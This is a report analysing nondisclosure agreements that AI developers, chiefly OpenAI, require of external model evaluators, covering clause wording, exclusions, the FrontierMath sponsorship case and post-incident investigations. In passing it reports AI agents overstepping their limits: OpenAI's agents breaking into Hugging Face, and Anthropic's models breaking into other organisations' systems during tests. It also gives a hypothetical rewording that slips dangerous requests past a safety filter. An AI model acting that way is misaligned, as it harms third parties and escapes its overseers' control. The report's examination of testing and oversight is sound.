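# Nondisclosure agreements for external AI model evaluators: what they cover, how long they last and whom they bind

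## What these agreements are and how much of them is public

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which someone who receives information promises to keep it secret and use it only for stated purposes. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let outside organisations test some of their models before release, and commonly ask them to sign an NDA first. These external evaluators look mostly for dangerous abilities: whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it would deceive the people supervising it.

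Developers increasingly cite outside test results to show governments and the public that a model is safe enough to release, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Anyone weighing those results needs to know what the tester's nondisclosure agreement allowed them to publish.

In this report, "NDA" can mean either a separate document or a few confidentiality clauses in a longer contract for services. The main public contract text, a set of excerpts from OpenAI, includes confidentiality clauses from a services contract, in which the tester is a "Supplier" performing "Services".

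### What the secrecy is for

OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), where it printed those excerpts, that testers sign so that it can share non-public information with them. For GPT-5, it gave testers access to early checkpoints (saved versions of the model, which may differ from the released one), some of its own test results, and versions with fewer safety measures. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Some experts used a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI trains to answer any request, including harmful ones.

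Charnock and colleagues describe how a leak of that material could do serious damage. An evaluator who can train the model further and inspect its safety filters learns what harm the model can do and how to get past the filters, which is what an attacker would want to know. One who sees log-probabilities, the likelihoods a model assigns to each possible next word, may be able to work out the model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to a rival.

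The same paper also lists reputational damage to the developer "if concerning model behaviours became public", which is a different kind of reason for secrecy. Withholding a way round a safety filter protects the public as well as the company, but withholding a worrying test result protects the company from exposure of the problems the test was meant to find. A broadly drafted NDA covers both, and much of the argument over these contracts is about how far a developer may use the need to protect the first kind of information to keep the second kind secret too.

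Sometimes the model itself is hardly secret. When OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, it asked outside reviewers to check its method for estimating the worst a malicious user could do with the model. Over several weeks, it shared records of test runs and details of how it had trained the model to misbehave. Since the weights were going to be public anyway, the sensitive part was presumably OpenAI's methods and results.

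In return, the tester gets early access to the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, says it received the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its June 2026 evaluation, along with a "railfree" version (much the same as a helpful-only model), raw chain of thought, a setup guide for outside assessors, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The biosecurity evaluator SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of the same model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

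Evaluators may still get little time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An evaluator can avoid signing an access agreement by waiting until a model is released, but the public then has the model before the evaluator's findings. METR marks its 2025 reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen as having no company involvement.

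### The parts of the contract

Most NDAs have the same working parts. Suppose a developer lends an unreleased model to a small biosecurity firm for three weeks in March.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who makes the promise, and who can enforce it | The developer and the firm. The firm's two virologists do not sign, so the firm has to bind them by other means. |
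| Definition of confidential information | What the firm must keep secret | The model, its replies to the virologists, and the developer's own test results |
| Permitted use | What the firm may do with the secret material | Measure how much the model knows about viruses, but not build a product from its answers |
| Exclusions | What the firm may talk about after all | The model's name, once the developer has announced it |
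| Term | The period in which newly shared information comes under the agreement | 1 to 21 March |
| Survival after termination | Which duties outlast that period, and for how long | The firm keeps the secrets for three more years |
| Remedies | What the developer can ask a court for if the firm breaks its promise | An order to take down a blog post, and money for the loss |

Real contracts mix these categories. For instance, one clause in OpenAI's excerpts covers both duration and survival, with a two-year period that starts at each disclosure and a longer duty for trade secrets.

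For an evaluator, the most important term is the definition of confidential information. In an ordinary business deal, one side shares a secret it already has, such as a recipe or a customer list. An evaluator creates new information, such as scores, transcripts and conclusions, so the parties have to decide whose secret that is. Unless an exception applies, the evaluator's own work product counts as OpenAI's Confidential Information under OpenAI's excerpts, so the evaluator needs permission to publish its results.

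The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in from public evidence. OpenAI published no remedies clause, so outsiders cannot tell what penalties a breach would carry. Evaluators may fear losing future access more than any legal penalty, because a developer that grants access voluntarily can refuse it next time without going to court.

An NDA is only one safeguard, and it does not physically prevent disclosure. Charnock and colleagues discuss it alongside technical controls, such as interfaces that let evaluators query a model without holding a copy, and logs of who opened which file. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, expects assessors to keep to confidentiality agreements and also wants developers to hand over "only the minimum information necessary". A developer that fully trusted the contract would have less need to limit what it shares, so the two demands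 are in tension.

The parties also have to agree on matters other than secrecy, such as the scope of a test and the reporting of incidents. Terms on these matters can appear in the same contract as the NDA clauses, but they serve a different purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached beyond their intended boundaries on the public internet during tests by UK AISI and by Irregular, a cybersecurity testing partner. It promised to review how it agrees the scope of a test with outside partners, and how and when they should report incidents.

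### Who signs

External evaluators vary considerably, including in how free they are to turn down an agreement over a bad clause.

METR is the best-documented case. Donors fund it, and it reports having accepted no funding from AI companies, so no developer can threaten its staff's salaries. But AI companies give it large amounts of free model access, and its pre-release work depends on access from them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

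Apollo Research argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and said that it generally asks its clients for market rates. It refuses work where the fee depends on the outcome, and it turns down grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as cash or as credits for using its models, and also rules out payment contingent on results. Even with these rules, a paid evaluator has a conflict of interest because it wants to be hired again, and so may be reluctant to negotiate over a confidentiality clause.

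Individual experts are a third and less discussed kind of signatory. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and rate, through surveys, how much it would help a novice. OpenAI described the exercise in its system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing. An academic in that role probably has no lawyer to review the draft agreement and no report of their own, so the developer's account may be the only one the public sees.

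UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies with public duties that no private evaluator has.

OpenAI may well use different agreements for different testers. The tester is called a "Supplier" in some of the published clauses and a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in another, which suggests at least two templates. OpenAI did not say who signed which.

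### The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC Evals tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and METR dates the resulting report to 17 March 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it took the name METR that December.

METR described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations in a statement titled *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, which was online by the end of May 2024. It wrote that nobody should regard it as having audited either model, as some people had come to say. The work "was all under NDA", and the team had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the findings would affect the decision to release, and the team lacked the access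 that a proper evaluation needs.

METR could quote OpenAI's own account of ARC's access. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that ARC received several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune it (train it further on chosen tasks) and never had the version that went on sale. That final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, both of which were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI concluded that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

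The NDA explains only part of these problems. An NDA can take away the right to speak, but the team also had no responsibility to speak, because no rule or agreement gave it one. The secrecy terms did not cause the poor access, since OpenAI had a promise of confidentiality and still withheld the final model. Despite the NDA, a report came out in March 2023, presumably with the companies' consent, but the evaluators had no assurance that they could have published a report the companies disliked.

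### The public evidence, developer by developer

There is very little evidence about what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, requires of evaluators. METR names it among the companies that have provided model access and free usage. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that xAI had shared more about its risk assessments than in the previous edition. Neither fact shows whether xAI asks evaluators to sign anything, or on what terms.

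There is a public record that agreements exist with Google DeepMind and Meta. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had advised METR on negotiating the agreements for a pilot study of Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. METR examined non-public information about each company's models and safeguards, wrote each company a private report, and published a joint report of more than 300 pages. The law firm's announcement gives none of the agreements' terms. It is advertising for the firm, but there is no obvious reason to doubt its claim that the agreements exist.

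The evidence on Anthropic comes mainly from METR, which states that the 2023 work on Claude was under NDA. METR (2026) also reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using non-public material that Anthropic supplied, and publicly judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Whatever METR had signed did not prevent it from publishing that judgment, but publication alone does not show whether METR had a right to publish or Anthropic simply chose not to object.

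Contract text from these four companies may be public somewhere, such as in a court file. The evidence above includes none, and it does not show that they use OpenAI's wording.

OpenAI's agreements have by far the largest public record, part of which describes the company's practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that evaluators may publish without OpenAI's approval once a model is out, provided that they ran their tests independently on the released version. The institute also surveys companies, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes six questions on outside testing before release. Another document, apparently OpenAI's filing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, names the American and British institutes, METR and Apollo Research as testers. Such lists identify the testers but give little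 information about the terms they agreed to.

METR said it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under "a standard NDA". Sato, a METR employee, had earlier listed in a forum comment the kinds of material missing from the public version of METR's GPT-5 report, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning. SecureBio did not mention an NDA in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because OpenAI has said in general terms that its assessors sign one.

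Even the frankest of these accounts is one party's description of a contract, published with the other party's approval. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, including the note explaining the NDA. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result of the review.

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators in an appendix to its November 2025 post. They are the best evidence available because they are the words that bind people, and OpenAI deserves some credit for printing them. But OpenAI, which drafted or negotiated the terms, also chose which passages to print. It calls the excerpts "illustrative" and gives no dates or names of signatories, and at least one passage has text removed. The excerpts cover the definition of Confidential Information, its permitted use, the exclusions, the duration and the right to publish.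 They also make the terms of the agreement confidential, which partly explains why evaluators have not published the rest.

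## What counts as confidential in the published contract text

The appendix to OpenAI's post of 19 November 2025 contains three passages of contract text. A publications clause sets the conditions for publishing and partly defines Confidential Information. A longer passage (the Supplier clause) has the fullest definition, three exclusions and a ban on other uses of the information. Both call the tester the "Supplier". The third passage (the Researcher clause) calls the tester a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party". It lists cases in which the duty of secrecy does not apply, but OpenAI did not print the duty itself.

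### What the definition covers

The Supplier clause makes the evaluator's work product, the terms of the agreement, and information about OpenAI confidential. The publications clause adds unreleased models and their outputs.

Information about OpenAI is the broadest category. It covers "any information, materials or knowledge" about the company, including its business, finances, products, programming techniques, customers, suppliers, technology and research. The information is confidential whether OpenAI disclosed it or the evaluator only had access to it while performing the services. If the virologists at the small biosecurity firm notice the name of a successor model in a log file, for example, the name is confidential even though OpenAI never told them about it. The word "knowledge" extends the duty to things they remember but never wrote down.

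The Supplier clause has no threshold for how sensitive information must be, so even a trivial fact about OpenAI is confidential unless the evaluator can find an exclusion that covers it. This makes the clause wider than the *Short-Form Services Agreement (Customer-Favorable)*, a model contract written to favour the customer and published by the Practising Law Institute (PLI), which trains lawyers. The PLI contract protects non-public information about the customer if someone has marked it as confidential or a reasonable person would understand that it is. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an undated contract for paying customers, has a similar test.

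The second category, "Supplier Work Product", is less clear because OpenAI did not publish its definition. In PLI's customer-favourable form, work product means everything the contractor produces that is "related in any way to the Services", and the customer owns all of it. OpenAI's term may also be broad, since the publications clause refers to work product that the Supplier "created or discovered", which fits findings as well as documents. The clause also provides for OpenAI to license work product back to the Supplier "as applicable", so OpenAI presumably owns the evaluator's work under at least some agreements.

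NDAs often cover the recipient's own notes. *Confidentiality Agreement* (Cooper, Levin and Pinkins, 2019), an annotated model agreement for use in Florida, covers any notes and analyses that contain, reflect or draw on the other side's confidential information, since disclosing a summary of a secret can do as much damage as disclosing the secret itself. The Supplier clause makes work product confidential without requiring that connection, so a test score is confidential even if it reveals nothing that OpenAI told the evaluator.

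A consulting clause from the University of Colorado Boulder is narrower. Information that the consultant generates can be the company's confidential information only if they produced it while performing the consulting services and outside their university work. A professor with this clause could advise a developer without giving it control over their own laboratory's results.

The third category covers "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". Read literally, this protects the wording of the contract but not the fact that a contract exists. The model agreement by Cooper and colleagues also makes it confidential that the parties are in discussions and have exchanged confidential information. OpenAI's printed text has no equivalent clause, although the word "suppliers" in the first category arguably covers the identity of its testers.

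The publications clause makes "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with their outputs and any work product the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the proposed publication date. The definition includes "versions and snapshots", so a checkpoint that OpenAI never releases stays non-public even if OpenAI has released a closely related version.

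Under OpenAI's Business Terms, paying customers own the model's outputs, and OpenAI has to protect those outputs as confidential information. By contrast, an evaluator's transcripts from an unreleased model are OpenAI's confidential information. The definition applies equally to transcripts that contain dangerous instructions and to those in which the model makes an arithmetic mistake.

### The ban on other uses

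Under the Supplier clause, the evaluator may use Confidential Information only "to perform Services for OpenAI". Any other use, "commercially or otherwise", breaches the contract even if the evaluator discloses nothing.

Restrictions on use are standard, and the model agreements from PLI and Cooper and colleagues both include one. They stop a recipient from building a product out of someone else's secrets. They affect evaluators much more, because evaluators' own results are among the things they may not use. For example, the biosecurity firm might discover that a certain rewording gets a dangerous request past OpenAI's filter. Read literally, the restriction bars the firm from adding that rewording to the test it runs on another developer's model in April, or from using OpenAI's scores as a private baseline for judging that model. Both uses would improve the April test without requiring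 the firm to reveal anything about OpenAI.

The publications clause loosens the ban somewhat. It lets the evaluator use work product for research, scientific or educational purposes if the use is non-commercial and does not disclose Confidential Information without permission. The clause requires OpenAI's written approval before "any publication or disclosure", so research that stays inside the firm seems not to need approval. But testing another developer's model for a fee is probably commercial. A donor-funded evaluator may therefore have more freedom to learn from its own results than a paid one, even if they do the same work.

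### The exclusions and who must prove them

Each set of exclusions belongs to its own passage, and the two sets differ.

| Exclusion | Supplier clause | Researcher clause |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | Yes, if the evaluator and its agents are not at fault | Yes, on similar terms |
| Already held | Yes, if the evaluator held it rightfully and without restriction | Yes, on similar terms |
| Received from a third party | Yes, if the third party had the right to disclose it | Yes, on similar terms |
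| Independently developed | No | Yes, if the people who developed it had no access to OpenAI's proprietary information |
| Who must prove it | The evaluator must demonstrate prior possession; the text is silent on the others | The evaluator must be able to document all four |

The Supplier clause excludes information in the "public domain", which here means publicly known rather than free of copyright. An announcement by OpenAI counts, and so does a leak that the firm did not cause. Confirming a rumour is riskier. If a newspaper cites an anonymous source for an April launch, the rumour is public but OpenAI's actual schedule may not be, and an evaluator who confirms the report adds information that was not public.

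PLI's customer-favourable form also exempts information that the public could readily find out by proper means. That would help an evaluator once a model is on sale, because anyone with an account could run the evaluator's test and work out the failure rate, even if nobody had yet done so. The Supplier clause exempts information only if it is already public or becomes public, so it would not be enough that someone could find it out.

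The third-party exclusion applies only if the source was free to disclose the information. If a friend at another testing organisation mentions a weakness in the same model, the friend has probably signed an NDA too, in which case the exclusion doesn't apply. Morgan Lewis' *Cracks in the Confidentiality Exception Boilerplate* (2021), a law firm's note on contract drafting, suggests a softer version that requires only that the recipient reasonably believe its source was free to disclose. The Supplier clause has no such allowance, so the evaluator bears the risk that its source was not.

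The exclusion for prior possession fits an evaluator's work badly. In the Supplier clause, it depends on what the evaluator held "at the time of disclosure", but OpenAI never discloses a failure rate to the firm that measured it. Morgan Lewis attributes such mismatches to drafters who copy the standard exclusions from NDAs for preliminary talks into services contracts. The law firm is mainly concerned for the customer, because a supplier might not have to keep secret the material it was paid to create if the contract protects only what the customer disclosed. The Supplier clause avoids this problem for OpenAI by explicitly listing work product as confidential.

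The Supplier clause expressly puts the burden of proof on the evaluator only for prior possession. For public information and third-party information, who bears the burden would depend on other terms and on the governing law, neither of which OpenAI published. In the Researcher clause, the words "can document" come before the whole list, so they apply to all four exclusions. Cooper and colleagues offer optional wording that requires documentary evidence, but only for prior possession and independent development. The Researcher clause's stricter rule is easy to meet for public information, because a dated link will do, but it is much harder to document what someone said over the phone. An evaluator who expects to rely on prior possession would benefit from keeping dated copies of its tests from before OpenAI's first briefing.

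The two passages also differ in what an exclusion does. Under the Supplier clause, excluded information is not Confidential Information. The Researcher clause doesn't change the information's status but lifts the duties, "without granting any right or license". A company might prefer this, according to Morgan Lewis, because information that one recipient learned independently may still be a trade secret if hardly anyone else knows it. Under either clause, the evaluator has no duty to keep excluded information secret, but the Researcher clause makes it clearer that OpenAI has not given up any ownership.

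### Why independent development appears only once

Independent development means working something out without using the other side's information. It can be a defence to a claim of trade-secret theft, according to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025), and two companies can each own the same secret if they developed it separately. A contract can be stricter than trade-secret law. Cooper and colleagues cite a 1989 case in which a Florida court found that the parties' confidential relationship justified enforcing an NDA over information that was not a trade secret.

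The exclusion matters when an evaluator learns the same fact in two ways. Suppose that in March OpenAI tells the firm's two virologists how its biological filter works. In May a colleague outside the project works out the same thing by experimenting on a public model. Under the Researcher clause, the firm could rely on the colleague's discovery if it had records to prove it. Under the Supplier clause, it would have to argue that the definition never covered her discovery because she made it outside the services. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI could reply that the firm already had the information from the March briefing and had promised to keep it secret.

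Even the Researcher clause offers less than it seems to, because the people who developed the information must not have used OpenAI's proprietary information and must also "have had no access" to it. Few comparable texts go that far. OpenAI's customer terms require only that the recipient did not use the information. IPWatchdog's *Planning for Independent Development* (2023) advises companies that they do not necessarily need a sealed "clean room", and that people who have seen someone else's sensitive data can still take part in independent development. At an evaluator whose six employees all attended the same briefing, nobody would meet OpenAI's no-access condition.

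OpenAI has not explained why the Supplier clause has no exclusion for independently developed information. The most likely reason is that the clause comes from a contract for services, where developing things is the supplier's job. If the clause had the exclusion, the biosecurity firm could say that it developed its failure rate independently, using its own staff and its own test, and the rule on work product would protect very little. Morgan Lewis raises this uncertainty when it asks whether the development has to be independent of the work under the agreement or of the parties' whole relationship.

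But a services contract can also exclude independently developed information from confidentiality. The customer-favourable version of PLI's services agreement has the same three exclusions as OpenAI's Supplier clause. PLI's *Short-Form Services Agreement (Vendor-Favorable)* adds one for independent development, and also treats the vendor's own tools and methods as the vendor's confidential information. So the omission from OpenAI's clause looks like a choice in favour of the customer, OpenAI. An evaluator with some bargaining power could reasonably ask for the exclusion, with wording to make clear that it does not cover the results of the engagement itself.

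### Where the wording seems to come from

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) apply to any supplier that "provides goods, services, or software" to the company, so the Supplier clause probably began as part of a general purchasing contract. That would explain why it mentions OpenAI's customers and financial condition, which someone testing a model for dangerous knowledge of viruses is unlikely to see. The publications clause was presumably written with model testers in mind, because an ordinary software vendor has no need for a definition of Non-Public Models.

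The Researcher clause uses different terms. Its "Receiving Party", "Disclosing Party" and "Proprietary Information" all appear in FindLaw's *Sample Mutual Nondisclosure Agreement*, which suggests that OpenAI's lawyers started from a standard NDA. The resemblance to a mutual agreement does not prove that OpenAI had to keep information secret in return, because PLI's *Unilateral Nondisclosure Agreement*, in which only the recipient makes promises, also has four exclusions, including independent development.

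If the passages do come from different templates, an evaluator that signed the Supplier clause cannot claim an exception for independent development, or the Researcher clause's two-year limit, unless its own contract includes them. It is also unclear what someone who signed the Researcher clause must keep confidential, because OpenAI published that clause's exclusions but not its definition of Proprietary Information, which could be narrower than the Supplier definition or just as wide.

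It is also unclear whether the publications clause and the Supplier clause belong to the same contract. Their shared main terms suggest that they do, but the Supplier clause already makes all work product confidential, so there would be little reason to repeat this in the publications clause for work done on unreleased models. An evaluator might argue that the narrower wording was meant to leave results from released models non-confidential. OpenAI could answer that its partial definition applies "without limitation" and so does not narrow the full one. The text missing from the start of the publications clause, which may well concern ownership of the work product, could settle the point.

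Because the excerpts are only illustrative, they are good evidence that at least some testers agreed to this wording, but much weaker evidence of what any particular evaluator agreed to. An evaluator may have negotiated better terms or signed a later version.

A court might also enforce a definition more narrowly than it is written. Cooper and colleagues warn that an overly broad definition may be unenforceable. They write that in Florida a party cannot protect what is common knowledge in its industry, and that courts must narrow a restriction that goes further than a legitimate business interest requires. Nothing in the excerpts indicates that Florida law applies to these contracts, and a small evaluator is unlikely to want to test the definition in court.

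### One failure rate, from test to conclusion

Suppose the biosecurity firm wrote a test last year for its own research, with 400 requests for dangerous help with viruses, each disguised as something innocent. In March it runs the test on OpenAI's unreleased model under the Supplier and publications clauses. The model gives useful answers to 60 requests, a failure rate of 15%, and the firm concludes that the safeguards are too weak for release.

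The test itself is the material most likely to fall outside the definition of confidential information, because it contains no information about OpenAI and existed before the engagement. However, the published text omits the definition of Supplier Work Product, which could be broad enough to include any material related to the services. The firm would then have to argue that it already possessed the test, using its dated copy from last year as evidence. That argument would not cover anything it added in March. If the virologists wrote 50 new requests after seeing how the model responded to the old ones, the new requests are probably work product, and they may also reveal something about OpenAI's filter.

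The transcripts are confidential for several reasons. The model's replies are outputs of a Non-Public Model and information about OpenAI's technology that the firm obtained through the services. The full set of records is probably also work product. The firm's original requests do not become confidential because they appear in a transcript, so it could still publish them from its own copy, but it could not show which of them worked.

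The virologists produced the 15% figure by reading the model's answers and counting, so it is not a model output. It is still confidential as work product that the firm "created or discovered" by using a Non-Public Model. None of the three exclusions in the Supplier clause applies while the figure is unpublished. Even if the firm had signed the Researcher clause, the exclusion for independent development would not help much, because the people who counted had access to the model. If OpenAI publishes the figure in its system card, the firm no longer has to keep it secret, but the transcripts and any breakdown by type of virus remain confidential.

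The conclusion is an opinion, but the contract treats it the same way as the figure. It is work product if it appears in a written report to OpenAI. If a virologist only says over dinner that the model is not ready, she is passing on "knowledge" about OpenAI's products that she gained through the services. A more general lesson is harder to classify. After testing models from four developers, the firm might decide that filters of a certain kind rarely work. It could say so without naming OpenAI or giving a number, but it would have used OpenAI's Confidential Information to reach that view. The ban on other uses therefore applies unless the permission for noncommercial research covers the work.

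Each step of this analysis would be the same if the model had refused all 400 requests. The published text does not distinguish between favourable and unfavourable results, so the firm could not announce even a perfect score. The table applies the Supplier and publications clauses to five kinds of information an evaluator might want to discuss.

| Item | Words that reach it | What could take it out |
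|---|---|---|
| The model's existence | "products" and "research and development"; the model itself is also a "Non-Public Model" | An announcement by OpenAI, or a leak that the evaluator did not cause |
| Its capabilities | "technology", if OpenAI describes them; "outputs" and "Supplier Work Product", if the evaluator measures them | Publication of the particular result |
| Its release date | "business" and "products"; no words mention dates specifically | An announcement, or a third party with the right to disclose the date |
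| Methods | "programming techniques" and "technology" for OpenAI's methods; possibly "Supplier Work Product" for the evaluator's | Publication; for the evaluator's own methods, proof that it had them before the engagement |
| Negative findings | "Supplier Work Product", including anything "created or discovered" by using a Non-Public Model | Publication of the particular finding; the same words cover positive findings |

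## Secrecy about the engagement itself: the model, the dates and the terms

An evaluator can reveal a developer's secrets without disclosing any test results. If one of the biosecurity firm's virologists tells a friend in March that she is testing a new OpenAI model, the friend learns that the model exists and that OpenAI thinks it is ready to show to outsiders. He also learns that a release may be near, since developers often leave outside testing until late. Anyone who heard about the hurried outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the time could have guessed that a launch was close. The choice of tester also reveals information, because a developer that hires virologists probably suspects that its model has some knowledge of viruses.

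Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for this secrecy, since rivals could use the information to bring forward their own launches and investors could trade on it. But the public may want to know that a powerful model exists before anyone sells it, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company, as METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. One of them involved an internal research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. An evaluator of such a model under terms like OpenAI's could not have told anyone that it existed.

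### When "no comment" is an answer

Refusing to discuss an engagement does not always keep it secret. Suppose a reporter asks a biosecurity firm whether it has access to Google DeepMind's next model, and the firm truthfully says no. If he then asks about OpenAI's next model and the firm declines to comment, he can reasonably conclude that it has access to that one.

How much he learns depends on how the firm usually responds to rumours. Suppose he first thought there was a 30% chance that the firm was testing the OpenAI model. If the firm denies every false rumour and declines to comment on true ones, its refusal raises that chance to 100%. If it also declines to comment on half of the false rumours, the refusal raises the chance to about 46%. The chance stays at 30% only if the firm gives the same reply whether or not the rumour is true.

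An evaluator that wants to keep an engagement secret has to refuse to confirm or deny access to any unreleased model, including models it has never seen. It has to adopt this policy before it has anything to hide, because a later change would be a clue. The policy also prevents it from correcting false rumours, even a rumour that it has tested a new model and found it safe. METR corrected a similar misunderstanding about its work on GPT-4 and Claude, but both models were already public, so the correction didn't reveal a secret launch. Staff can also reveal an engagement by accident, in a calendar entry or an invoice. Codenames like METR's help to prevent this.

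### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

The best-documented case of a hidden engagement involves FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, announced it in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. The public first heard of OpenAI's involvement on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's FrontierMath score.

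Epoch AI has given two accounts of what its contract said. In reply to a forum post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that it was "restricted from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched". He said the contract specifically prevented Epoch from revealing who had paid or that OpenAI had access to much of the dataset. Epoch later said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which is closer to an approval right. It said it asked for permission before the November announcement and received it before the o3 announcement.

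Both accounts can be true, since a contract can forbid disclosure unless the other side agrees. According to the second, Epoch asked for permission in time, but the benchmark still came out without OpenAI's name on it. Neither account includes OpenAI's reason. OpenAI may have worried that if it were named in November, rivals would learn that it was about to release a model with unusual mathematical ability.

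The accounts of what Epoch could tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems are harder to reconcile. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the ability to be open with them. But Epoch said in its formal statement that the agreement had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It told some of them that a lab was paying, did not tell others, and did not name the lab to anyone. The contract therefore explains why the mathematicians did not hear OpenAI's name, but not why many of them did not know that any AI company was involved, for which Epoch has accepted the blame.

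The contributors also signed NDAs, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or put them into online tools such as Overleaf. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that there were more than 60 contributors and that their NDAs covered only the problems. According to the forum post, most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. They were protecting the problems from AI companies while one such company had access to them, and commenters under the post argued that some would have refused to take part if they had known.

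A new version of the FrontierMath paper eventually disclosed OpenAI's involvement, but only by thanking it for its "support in creating the benchmark", which could mean many things besides money. Epoch has acknowledged that it did not explain then who owned the problems or who could see them. OpenAI's permission had removed the legal obstacle to naming it, but contributors did not learn these details until later.

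FrontierMath is only indirect evidence about safety testing. Epoch was building a commissioned benchmark and kept its sponsor's identity secret, whereas evaluators usually have to keep an unreleased model secret. The case shows that OpenAI has used a contract to control when a partner could name it, and that the partner's reputation suffered when the facts came out, but it does not show that OpenAI's safety testers have to hide their involvement. Epoch has since promised to publish sponsorship and data access arrangements for its benchmarks, and to tell contributors about them before they start.

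One commenter under the post suggested detecting such arrangements by asking an organisation whether it has an undisclosed funder and letting it reply "yes", "no" or "can't reply". An organisation with no secret funder has little reason to choose the third answer, so "can't reply" would effectively mean "yes". An evaluator would try to prevent this inference by never commenting. Answering would also be risky for anyone bound by a strict NDA, since a developer might treat the answer as a disclosure. Denials about third parties can be just as revealing. A former adviser to the project confirmed in the same discussion that Epoch was not giving the problems to other AI companies, such as xAI. This was harmless by then, but in November a list of companies without access would have pointed to OpenAI by elimination.

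### Why outsiders cannot compare agreements

An evaluator that is allowed to say it worked with OpenAI may still be unable to disclose the terms, because the Supplier clause makes them confidential. This gives OpenAI an advantage in negotiation, since only OpenAI knows what every tester has agreed to. If the biosecurity firm asks for an exclusion for independent development, it cannot easily find out whether OpenAI has granted one to anyone else. METR's description of its GPT-5.6 Sol agreement as "a standard NDA" is also hard to interpret, because few people outside OpenAI can know what is standard.

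Secret terms also make published results harder to interpret. Suppose two evaluators publish reports on the same model, and only one mentions a weakness in the model's safeguards. The other may have missed the weakness, or it may have found it but been barred by contract from reporting it. Readers can't tell which without knowing the terms. In Epoch's case, they have two descriptions of the contract, with different emphases, but not the contract itself.

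Developers have some good reasons to keep parts of a contract private, such as any fees or descriptions of security arrangements that would help an intruder. Those reasons don't apply to clauses on how long secrecy lasts or who approves a publication. OpenAI published clauses on both in November 2025, which suggests it saw little harm in doing so.

The Supplier clause also does not make clear whether an evaluator may summarise the terms in its own words. A cautious evaluator would assume that it may not, and would ask for permission before starting work, while it can still decline the job.

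### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, obtained that permission in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July and later asked the two organisations to analyse part of the incident, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

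According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agreed at the outset to let the investigators describe the "high-level scope and terms" of the engagement, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. METR used a statement at the top of the report to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not describe, and said that it had not.

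This permission falls short of publishing the contract, but METR used it to explain what shaped its public report. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw chain of thought, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty for intellectual property reasons. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR acknowledged a further pressure that did not come from the contract. It knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

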